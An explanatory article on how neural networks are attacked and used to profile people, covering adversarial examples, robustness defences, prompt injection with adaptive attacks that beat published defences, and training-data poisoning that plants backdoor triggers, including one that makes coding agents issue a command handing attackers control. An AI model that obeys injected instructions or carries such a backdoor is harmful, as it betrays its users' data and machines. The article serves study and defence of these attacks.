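# How neural networks can be hacked, and how they can be used to profile individuals

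## What does it mean to hack a neural network, and what is a model of a person?

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Neural networks filter spam, recognise road signs and power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Attackers can hack a network by making it give wrong answers, planting hidden behaviour in it or extracting private data from it. They can also use a network to profile a person, by working out an anonymous writer's age, income or name from online posts, or by predicting how the person will react to a message.

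Someone can profile a stranger with a downloaded or rented network, without hacking anything. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the privacy risks of language models, describes an attacker who has a model infer a user's demographic details from public posts and so identifies the person behind the account. Another way to profile someone is to hijack a network that somebody else runs. People tell chatbots a great deal, and the survey describes conversation histories as a rich store of preferences, habits and secrets, so an attacker who hijacks the right assistant obtains information that the victim gave it directly.

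### How a network learns and runs

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, which were loosely inspired by brain cells. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before it, combines them into a single number and passes that on. Every connection between two neurons has a strength, called its weight. If a neuron receives the numbers x₁ and x₂ over connections with weights w₁ and w₂, it computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and applies a fixed function to the result.

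A toy spam filter with a single neuron shows the principle. Its first input, x₁, is 1 if an email contains the word "prize" and 0 otherwise. Its second input, x₂, is 1 if the sender is in the recipient's address book and 0 otherwise. The inputs have weights 2 and −3, and the filter marks an email as spam when the weighted sum, 2x₁ − 3x₂, is above zero. A stranger's email containing "prize" scores 2 and goes to the spam folder. The same email from someone in the address book scores 2 − 3 = −1 and reaches the inbox.

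In a real network, nobody picks the weights by hand. A training algorithm repeatedly runs the network on a large set of examples, compares its outputs with the desired ones, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science on general-purpose AI, describes how the first layers of an image network may come to detect edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine to pick out faces or objects. Engineers don't specify these features. The network learns them from the examples, so anyone who can add examples to the training set gains some influence over what the network does.

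An input is whatever someone submits to the finished network, such as a photograph, a sentence or an email. A spammer can attack the toy filter by changing the input, writing "award" instead of "prize". The spammer can also change the weights by sending many harmless emails about prizes. If there are enough of these emails and recipients don't report them as spam, the next round of training moves the weight of "prize" from 2 towards 0. Much of the technical literature on attacks develops one of these two methods.

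A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers called embeddings, and training arranges them so that similar things have similar embeddings. If each list had three numbers, "dog" might become (0.8, 0.1, 0.3), "puppy" (0.7, 0.2, 0.3) and "invoice" (0.0, 0.9, 0.1). Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. A computer can measure how alike two texts are by the distance between their embeddings. A film service can also compute an embedding for each subscriber from their viewing. Subscribers with the same tastes end up close together, though no single number represents a taste such as liking westerns.

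A language model is a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given the words "The nurse checked the patient's", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, with a high probability for "pulse" and a very low one for "carburettor". Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps to write whole pages. Developers first pre-train the model on text from across the internet. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on smaller, more specialised data and often on people's ratings of its answers.

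People use AI models through systems that include other software. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat window, filters and web access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans, adapt over tasks of many steps and act on its environment with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files or taking actions on the web. Typically, the model writes a request for a tool, such as a search or a payment, and the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the task is done. An attacker can do more harm through an agent than through a chatbot, because an agent's wrong answer may send money or delete a folder rather than just misinform one reader.

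An assistant with memory keeps notes about its user between conversations, and its software adds the relevant notes to the model's input when the user returns. This doesn't require changing the model's weights. Personal information can therefore be in the weights (if the training set included the person's data), in the text of the current conversation, or in a separate store of notes and documents. Attacks and protections differ for each location.

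### Sorting attacks by goal, stage and access

Hacking a neural network here means exploiting the way it learns and computes. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers attacks of this type and leaves break-ins to the surrounding computers to conventional cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes an example. The campaign's operators tried to extract the hidden reasoning that OpenAI's models produce while working through a task. They did this by manipulating their exchanges with the models, without breaking encryption or entering a database.

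Cryptographers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues point out that no comparable proofs exist for widely used learning algorithms, so engineers mostly adopt defences because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

NIST classifies attacks first by the attacker's goal. An availability breakdown disrupts a system so that legitimate users cannot get timely and reliable service. For example, an attacker might send a shop's customer-service chatbot requests designed to consume as much computation as possible, leaving real customers waiting. An integrity violation corrupts the system's output, such as when someone alters a stop sign so that a car's software reads it as a speed-limit sign and the car drives on. Because the system keeps running and may seem to work normally, this kind of attack is harder to notice than an outage.

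A privacy compromise extracts information that the system's owner meant to keep restricted. Suppose a hospital trains a model on the records of patients with one rare disease. An attacker who works out that a neighbour's record was in the training data learns the neighbour's diagnosis, even if the model never outputs any of the record. Researchers call this attack membership inference. NIST's privacy category is broader than the everyday meaning of privacy because it also covers the model's own secrets, such as its weights and design.

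For generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, the 2025 edition lists a fourth goal, misuse enablement. The attacker is often the customer. In a jailbreak, for example, a user gets a chatbot to give instructions that its developer's restrictions should have blocked. A single technique can serve several goals. Prompt injection, in which an AI system follows instructions in an attacker's text as if they came from the user, appears in the taxonomy under all four.

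Attacks also differ in when they happen. During training, an attacker may control some of the examples, their labels, the training code or the weights. Once the model is in use, the attacker works through its inputs. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. It involves both stages, because the attacker plants it during training and supplies the trigger later. The two stages can also overlap. Vassilev and colleagues describe how attackers sent millions of emails to try to mislead the classifier behind Gmail's spam filter, so that later malicious messages would pass. They could try this after the filter's release because Google kept updating it on newly received mail.

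Generative AI also spreads training across several organisations. One company may pre-train a large model, another fine-tune it for law firms, and a third build it into an agent. A flaw that an attacker plants in the pre-trained model can reach every product built on it.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and model architecture, and may also know its defences. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, are harder to classify. Researchers usually call attacks on them white-box, but developers often keep the training data private, which makes the attacks gray-box under NIST's stricter definition for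 predictive systems.

Testers use white-box attacks even on models whose weights are secret, because these attacks show how a system holds up in the worst case. A defence that works only while its design is secret fails once someone discovers the design. Knowledge of a system is also distinct from access to it. Someone who knows nothing about a company's assistant may still control a web page that the assistant will read, which is enough for some attacks.

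In model theft, an attacker copies a model through its answers, either by calculating some of its weights exactly or by training a cheaper model to imitate its replies. *From Models to Services* (2026) distinguishes these two lines of work. Imitation of this kind is a form of distillation, which Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls a legitimate way for a laboratory to make smaller versions of its own models. But in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese firms of using it to copy American models without permission. Vassilev and colleagues observe that theft is often a step towards another attack, since knowing the weights and architecture allows an outsider to mount stronger white-box and gray-box attacks.

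### The layers of a profile

A profile is a collection of facts and inferences about one identified or identifiable person. Dividing it into four layers is useful because each layer is built differently and is prone to different errors.

A woman might post on a gardening forum under an invented name and mention that she keeps bees, has two sons and works nights. Anyone patient enough to read her posts can collect these stated facts, but they can mislead because people joke and exaggerate, and their circumstances change.

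Her posts also mention ward rounds, and she uses a word for a bread roll that is common in one part of the country. A reader or a language model might conclude that she is a nurse in her forties from that region. These are inferred facts, and researchers call the process attribute inference. (NIST's taxonomy uses the term more narrowly, for working out a sensitive detail of a record in a model's training data.) An inference is only probable, and she may be a hospital porter instead. Inferred facts are also harder to retract than stated ones, because the clues may be scattered across fifty posts rather than contained in one that she can delete.

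The next layer is the link to a real name. If a local newspaper once interviewed a beekeeper with two sons about working night shifts, someone can connect the forum account to her. Deanonymisation means linking an anonymous or pseudonymous record to the person behind it. An error at this layer harms a stranger by attaching everything in the profile to them.

The last layer is a predictive model, which estimates what she will say or do, such as whether she would open an email about changes to the hospital rota or how she would answer a question she hasn't been asked yet. It may be a few rules, an embedding that no human can read, or a digital twin, which is a language model given her data and told to answer as she would. Its usefulness depends on how often its predictions are correct, and it can predict well without containing any fact about her that anyone could write down.

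The layers don't have to be filled in this order. An advertising system can predict a user's purchases without learning their name, and a telephone directory lists names with almost no other information. Attacks on networks can fill any of the layers. Membership inference against the hospital's model would add a diagnosis, and a break-in to an assistant's memory might reveal stated facts, inferences and a name together.

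### Precision and recall

To understand any claim that a network can name or describe people, readers need to know the method's precision (the share of its guesses that are right) and recall (the share of all true cases that it finds).

Suppose that 100 anonymous accounts belong to people on a list of names, and a program tries to match accounts to names. It names 50 accounts, 40 of them correctly, and leaves the rest blank. Its precision is 40 out of 50, or 80%, and its recall is 40 out of 100, or 40%. The operator can raise one figure by accepting a lower value for the other. If the program answers only when the match is very strong, it might name just 10 accounts and get all of them right, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%. If it has to name every account, it might get 55 right, and both figures would be 55%.

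Low precision is most dangerous for people the program could wrongly accuse, while recall matters more to people hiding behind a pseudonym. Even low recall can expose many people. If the cautious setting performed equally well on a million accounts, it would correctly name 100,000 people. Equal performance at that scale is far from certain, because a longer list of names offers more chances of a false match.

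## How can an attacker change what a trained network does through its input?

An attacker who cannot change a network's weights can still control some of its input. The standard attack on image networks is the adversarial example, an input altered slightly to make a trained network get it wrong. For language models, it is prompt injection. Researchers have studied adversarial examples for more than a decade and can state fairly precisely how well the defences work. Defences against prompt injection are newer, and many that did well in their first tests have since failed.

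### Why tiny changes can fool a network

The spammer who writes "award" instead of "prize" changes one input to the toy filter. With a photograph, an attacker can change many thousands of inputs, and small changes to all of them can have a large effect on the network's output even if nobody can see the difference.

A single neuron might have 10,000 inputs, such as the pixels of a small greyscale image whose brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and weights that are all either 0.1 or −0.1. The attacker makes each pixel with a positive weight brighter by 0.01 and each pixel with a negative weight darker by 0.01. Each change raises the weighted sum by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so together they raise it by 10. In the toy spam filter, a change of 3 was enough to move an email from the spam folder to the inbox.

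Random noise of the same size does far less. If a coin toss decided whether each pixel became brighter or darker, most of the effects would cancel, and the sum would typically move by about 0.1.

This explanation comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). With n inputs, weights of average size m and a shift of ε (epsilon) per input, the sum changes by ε × m × n. This change grows with the number of inputs, although no single input moves by more than ε. Real networks have many layers and are not simple sums, but engineers choose neurons that behave almost linearly because they make networks easier to train. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that this leaves real networks vulnerable to the same effect.

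In a network with many layers, the attacker can't read the right direction for each pixel off a single list of weights. The gradient supplies it. Let J(θ, x, y) be the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is when its weights are θ, the input is x and the correct answer is y. The gradient of J with respect to x lists, for each pixel, how quickly the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter. Training uses a similar calculation to adjust the weights so that the loss falls. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image so that the loss rises:

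x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, +1 or −1, so each pixel moves up or down by ε. Goodfellow and his co-authors called this the fast gradient sign method, and it needs only one backward pass through the network. On one photograph, an ε of 0.007, about the smallest brightness step an ordinary image file can record, changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading image network of the time. On handwritten digits they used a much larger ε of 0.25, which still left the digits easy for people to read. One network misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

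Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had reported the phenomenon about a year earlier in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used a slower search to find the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong answer, and found one for every image they tried. The network classified every photograph in a varied set as "ostrich" after changes that were hard to see. Networks still classified digits correctly about half the time under so much random noise that people could hardly read them, while much smaller deliberate changes reduced accuracy to zero.

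An altered image that fools one network, known as an adversarial example, often fools others too. Szegedy and colleagues altered images of digits to fool a simple one-layer classifier, and a deeper network then got 35.9% of them wrong. Random noise of the same strength caused that network no errors. Adversarial examples even carried over between networks trained on separate halves of the data. An attacker who can't see a company's weights can therefore build a substitute model, alter an image to fool it, and try that image on the real system. Vassilev and colleagues list cases in which altered images made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes, and in which systems in high-security settings misidentified people wearing glasses.

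### Adversarial training

The most common defence is to train the network on altered images as well, with the correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues counted ordinary and altered digits equally in training and kept generating new altered ones using the network's current weights. The error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training on digits with random noise left it above 86%. Accuracy on unaltered digits improved slightly, so the only drawback seemed to be the extra computing time.

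Developers now usually use projected gradient descent, which replaces the single gradient step with several smaller ones. After each step, they bring any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to that limit. In each round of training, they search for a nearly worst-case version of each image this way, then adjust the weights to handle it. With a three-step search, training takes roughly four times as much computation as usual.

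On images harder than handwritten digits, adversarial training gives only partial protection and lowers accuracy on untouched images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared ordinary models with 186 adversarially trained ones from RobustBench, a public ranking that tests each model with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attack methods. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the attacker may change each colour value by up to 4 of the 255 steps in an image file. The most robust model classified 78.8% of untouched photographs correctly and 62.1% under attack, while the best ordinary model classified 91.0% of untouched photographs correctly. On CIFAR-10, which has tiny images in ten categories, the most robust model scored 93.6% on untouched images and 75.3% under attack, with changes of up to 8 steps. With a hundred categories, the figures fell to 75.1% and 44.8%.

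Comparing a robust model with the best ordinary one overstates the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the two often differ in architecture as well as training. When Bunzel matched models by architecture, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by an average of 8.5 percentage points on ImageNet, 7.6 on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. The two CIFAR averages are rougher because he had to match many of those models with a closely related architecture. The loss has been shrinking, as robust ImageNet models published in 2019 averaged 62.6% accuracy on unaltered photographs and those from 2024 averaged 77.4%. RobustBench has no models newer than 2024, so its ranking may not reflect what is now possible.

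Adversarial training does not prove that a model will resist every attack. A model's score under AutoAttack is only an upper limit on its accuracy against the best possible attack, because a stronger method may exist. The score also covers only one type of change, so a model hardened against faint changes to every pixel may still fail when someone puts a bright sticker on the object. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, a 2026 study of robust ImageNet models, concludes that robustness does not necessarily make a network categorize images as people do.

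### Certified robustness

Certified methods aim to prove that no change to an input within a stated limit can alter the network's answer. Randomised smoothing, for example, makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. A slight change to the original shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so each answer's share of the vote can change only by a limited amount. A small change therefore can't overturn a clear enough majority.

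*Position* (2025) gives the formula for the distance r within which the answer is safe:

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is the winning answer's share of the vote and p₂ is the runner-up's. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28. The system tests only a sample of the possible noisy copies, so it uses a cautious low estimate for p₁ and a cautious high one for p₂. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, r is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

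The size of an attack, for comparison with r, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each colour value, so if the attacker spreads the change evenly, the same r allows less change per value in an image with more values. In a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, a limit of 0.64 allows each one to move by about 3 of its 255 steps. In an ImageNet photograph at the usual size, which has about 150,000 values, the same limit allows less than half a step each. Changing every value in the photograph by one step, the smallest change the file can record, therefore puts the attack outside the guarantee.

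*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that the method works with any classifier, without modification, because the proof depends only on the votes. In practice, though, a network that has never seen noisy images classifies them badly. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that are proven safe up to a given limit. On CIFAR-10, an older smoothing method that limits the sum of all the changes had a certified accuracy of 69.8% at a limit of 0.5 and 29.2% at a limit of 3. Without noise in its training, the model scored about 10%, no better than guessing among ten categories. The votes also take time, since each image may need thousands of runs. The Laplace-bridged method replaces much of the sampling with calculation, which makes certification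 nearly ten times faster.

Even a perfect certificate guarantees only something narrow. The network's original answer may be wrong, and the proof doesn't cover an attacker who rotates the image or places a new object in the scene. *Position* argues, for similar reasons, that certified robustness doesn't yet amount to security.

### Why language models obey text that they should only read

The limit ε makes proofs and scores possible for images. Prompt injection has no such limit. As long as the text reaches the model, attackers can write anything, at any length, and it doesn't have to resemble anything harmless.

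When someone uses an AI assistant, the surrounding software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents or web pages into one sequence of tokens. Special tokens mark where each part begins, but the model runs the same calculation over the whole sequence and uses all of it to predict the next token. Fine-tuning adjusts weights throughout the model to make it more likely to follow the user than a sentence in a document, but unusual text can override this tendency.

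Conventional software can avoid this problem. A well-written program sends a customer's name to a database in a separate slot, and the database never executes anything in that slot, even if the "name" is a command. A language model has no such slot, and it would be hard to say what belongs in one. For example, if a user asks an assistant to do whatever the manager's latest email requests, the assistant has to act on the text of that email but not on a forged one. According to the blog Superalign, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that developers may never fully solve prompt injection within the model, because current designs cannot reliably separate data from instructions.

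An injection is direct when the attacker types it into the system and indirect when the attacker puts it in a web page, email or file that the system reads later. Indirect injection is the greater danger for ordinary users, because they may never see the text. For example, an assistant that summarises a user's email might follow instructions in one message to forward the others to a stranger.

Models that accept images are also vulnerable to adversarial examples. Many of them process images through a network called CLIP, which learns to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. Malik (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found the ordinary CLIP severely vulnerable to small image changes. Adversarial training on large sets of image-text pairs, early in development, helped most. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses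 in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues on agents that browse the web visually. Imperceptible changes to less than 5% of a page's pixels redirected the agents 67% of the time. Giving agents extra steps to reflect on their choices made some attacks more successful, apparently because the altered content had more chances to influence their reasoning.

### Why fixed tests mislead

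Developers have tried to train or instruct models to ignore injected text, and many have published impressive results. But they often test these defenses on a fixed list of attack texts that worked on some earlier model, which doesn't show whether the defenses would stop an attacker who adapts to them. For example, the toy spam filter could catch a hundred old spam emails that all contain "prize" and still miss a new one that says "award".

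An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defence being tested. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. In their automated attacks, a program writes a batch of texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results, and uses the best texts to write the next batch. The researchers also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

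Some of the defences only add text to the model's input. Spotlighting marks which parts of the input to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted document so that the model reads it last. Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. The human contestants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

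Training the model to resist did little better. MetaSecAlign, which fine-tunes a model on examples of injection, let through 2% of the fixed attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones. Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, failed every time. Nasr and colleagues compare this to early work on images, where training on a prepared set of altered pictures also failed against new ones. Adversarial training gave image networks real resistance only when developers searched for new attacks throughout training. Such a search is harder with text, because a token can't be changed by a tiny amount as a pixel can, and a small change of wording can have unpredictable effects.

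Another defense is to place a filter in front of the model, usually a smaller neural network that flags suspicious text but has the same weaknesses as the model. Adaptive attacks got past three of the four filters tested more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many of the successful texts looked like routine office notices, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also block many real notices.

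The remaining defences rely on a secret. MELON, for instance, runs the agent a second time with a different, hidden request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the instruction probably came from the document, and MELON flags it. An automated search for attacks got past MELON 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked, and 95% of the time with it.

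These experiments show whether someone can break a defence, but they don't measure the resources needed. The attackers had plenty of computing power and, when attacking filters, could see the filter's confidence score. A criminal may have neither. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are still useful against careless or opportunistic attackers. But their results show that a low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks isn't evidence of security. Surviving an automated adaptive attack isn't proof either, because on a selected set of cases the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded every time.

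Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Indirect Prompt Injections* by testing a defense. They had a second language model clean every document or tool result before the agent saw it. On AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, the success rate of attacks on an agent running GPT-4o fell from 57.7% to zero. But when they examined the benchmarks, they found weak attacks, programming errors and poor definitions of success. One benchmark counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used certain tools, even if the tool did nothing harmful.

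### Agents on the web, and the newest models

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, extended adaptive testing to agents that browse websites. They placed harmless-looking pop-ups on copies of ten real sites. Each pop-up had a button that led to a file download, a fake login page or a request for permissions, and the attacker could revise the pop-up as many as ten times after seeing how the defence reacted. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the harmful action, for example by typing into the fake login page. Averaged over the defences, about 92% of attempts succeeded, both for agents that see only a screenshot and for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and links.

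That average needs careful interpretation because the attacks already succeeded around 90% of the time without any defence, and most of the defences made no difference even to the fixed pop-ups. Adapting the attacks mattered against the few defences that did. SnapGuard, which checks screenshots for telltale patterns, held the fixed attacks to a 15.9% success rate on one type of agent, but the adaptive attacks reached 80.6%. Several of the defences had stopped nearly all the pop-ups in an older benchmark, where the malicious aim is written out on the screen. The agents in the main experiment ran on a small open-weight model, so the figures are weak evidence of how the strongest commercial agents would do, although the pop-ups also worked on agents running two other open-weight models.

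Zhang and colleagues then retrained one detector on their own attack pages. It stopped every attack, but it also raised false alarms on 39% of harmless pop-ups for one type of agent and 77% for the other. The comparison uses the original pop-ups, so it doesn't show what would happen if the attacker adapted again.

Developers now test their leading models against repeated attacks, and the results depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat describes the February 2026 system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. At least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 would almost certainly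 succeed, so some test scenarios must be much harder to attack than others. Repetition still matters a great deal, because an attacker can put the same text, or variations of it, on as many web pages as they like.

Later models have improved. Digital Applied (2026), citing the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, reports that adaptive attacks in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. In the same card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark by Gray Swan, an external AI security company. On computer-use tests, however, Mythos 5 scored between its predecessors Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. In its safety overview, OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol.

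*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that developers have made their safeguards much harder to get around, but that skilled people and automated attacks can still do so consistently. It cites a study that found more than 60,000 successful exploits against the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems, and it calls adversarial training "a standard but flawed defense". Because these defenses can fail, some engineers now assume that a prompt injection will sometimes succeed and restrict what the agent can do afterwards.

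### Inputs that stop a system from working

Some attackers want to make a system slow, expensive or useless, rather than get a particular wrong answer from it. For example, they can tie up a shop's chatbot with requests that take a lot of computation, which Vassilev and colleagues call an energy-latency attack.

Language models are vulnerable to attacks that increase computation because they run once for every token they write. If an attacker can get a chatbot that normally answers in 200 tokens to write 20,000, each of the attacker's messages takes as much computation as a hundred ordinary replies. An agent can use even more, since a planted instruction may make it repeat the same searches many times. Limits on reply length, number of steps and requests per user contain much of the damage. They work less well against indirect injection, where a legitimate user sends the request and pays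 for it.

An attacker can also make a system refuse legitimate work, for example by planting text in a shared document that causes an assistant not to process it. An attack can disrupt a task even when the assistant doesn't follow the injected instructions. In the AgentDojo experiments by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, an undefended agent completed 83% of its users' tasks without attack text and 50% with it.

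Defences can make disruption worse. With an injection detector, attackers achieved their goal only 8% of the time, but the agent completed only 41% of tasks when nobody was attacking it and 21% under attack. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt people's work would have had more success against the protected agent than the unprotected one. DeAction, one of the web-agent defences Zhang and colleagues tested, checks whether each action fits the user's request. It raised an alarm in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages when used with agents that receive a list of the page's elements.

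## How can an attacker tamper with a network while it is being trained?

In data poisoning, an attacker adds examples to the training data so that the training algorithm sets the network's weights to suit the attacker. Adversarial examples and prompt injections, by contrast, leave the weights unchanged. The attacker often aims to create a backdoor, which affects the model's behavior only when a trigger appears, so the model can pass its tests and reach users with the backdoor in place.

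### Who can place data in a training set

Most pre-training text comes from the public web, where anyone can write. An attacker could edit Wikipedia articles, post comments under other people's articles, or buy an expired web address that a published dataset still lists and put new text there.

Fine-tuning data is harder to reach, but companies often get it from outside contractors, and an attacker might be one of them. An attacker can also bypass the developer by fine-tuning a backdoor into an open-weight model and uploading the result for others to download.

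Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes backdoors from malicious code hidden in a model's files, which ordinary malware scanners can look for. A backdoor in the weights is only a pattern in a very large table of numbers. (Planting false notes in an assistant's memory also changes its behaviour, but leaves the weights alone.)

### How a trigger takes hold

Suppose the toy spam filter has a third input, x₃, which is 1 if an email contains the made-up word "quillfern" and 0 otherwise. No ordinary email contains the word, so its weight stays at 0. A spammer then adds a few emails to the training set that contain both "prize" and "quillfern" and are labelled legitimate. Each scores 2, which is too high for its label, so the training algorithm lowers the weights of both words.

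Thousands of ordinary spam emails about prizes soon bring the weight of "prize" back to about 2. They don't change the weight of "quillfern", because they don't contain that word and the algorithm changes a weight only when its input isn't zero. After enough rounds, the weight of "quillfern" might reach −3. A stranger's email about a prize still scores 2 and goes to the spam folder, but with "quillfern" added it scores 2 − 3 = −1 and reaches the inbox.

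Every email without the word gets the same score as before, so ordinary testing misses the backdoor unless a tester guesses the word.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a language model trained to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. But in some of the training examples, an odd two-word phrase came before the question and the answer agreed with the user. After training, the model would correct a user who thought the capital of Peru was Quito, unless the phrase came first. Its accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at about 88%.

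Triggers can take forms other than odd phrases. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a move towards triggers that read like normal text. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) lists stranger ones, including fragments scattered across a conversation and the act of fine-tuning the model.

### The 250-document experiment

Earlier research on poisoned pre-training data assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the percentage matters. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per weight, a ratio that earlier research found efficient. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6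 billion to 260 billion tokens.

The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each set. Each document consisted of the opening of an ordinary text, a trigger phrase and a string of random tokens. The goal was for the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They trained three models for every combination, 72 in total.

Souly and colleagues measured the effect by comparing the perplexity of the models' writing with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of 50 already means visibly garbled writing. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

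The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the largest training set, which has 260 billion tokens. It is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens that the smallest model would normally get, a share more than 20 times as large, yet the attack worked about equally well.

If an attacker needed 0.1% of the data, poisoning the largest set would take about 155,000 documents of this length, and a set a hundred times larger would take 15 million. If about 250 are enough whatever the size, the attacker needs no more documents as developers collect more text from more places. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models make up for the dilution by learning from fewer examples. The toy filter suggests another reason, that ordinary text rarely contains the trigger and so does little to undo what the model has learned about it. Ordinary text can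 still weaken a backdoor in a real network, where many tasks share the same weights. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present, and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They fitted this formula to the results, where n is the size of the dataset and β (beta) the number of poisoned examples:

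attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

By this formula, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples for an 80% success rate when n is 1,000, and about 34 when n is 100,000. The researchers caution that other formulas might fit the results equally well.

### Objections to the result

The experiment added the poisoned documents directly to the training data, tested models with up to 13 billion weights, and did not put the pre-trained models through realistic safety training. Its main backdoor was also very simple. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that the result makes poisoning more plausible, but argues that it doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

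Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous behaviour in agents they trained to operate a computer by writing commands. They poisoned the pre-training data so that a trigger would make an agent write a command that gives the attacker control of the user's machine. Poisoned and clean models scored almost the same on general ability tests (58.5% and 58.3% at the largest size).

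When 0.1% of the 100 billion training tokens were poisoned, the largest agent, which had 4 billion weights, wrote the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts. The trigger was a kind of file path that would occur naturally on the target's computers. Larger models were more vulnerable, with rates of 13.1% at 0.6 billion weights and 51.9% at 1.7 billion. When the trigger was instead a rare string that the attacker had to place in something the agent would read, the largest agent's rate was only 10.5%.

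These results only partly answer the objection, because 0.1% of that training set is about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. In a single run with the rare string, cutting the number of poisoned documents to 2,500 reduced the success rate from 20% to 1.4%.

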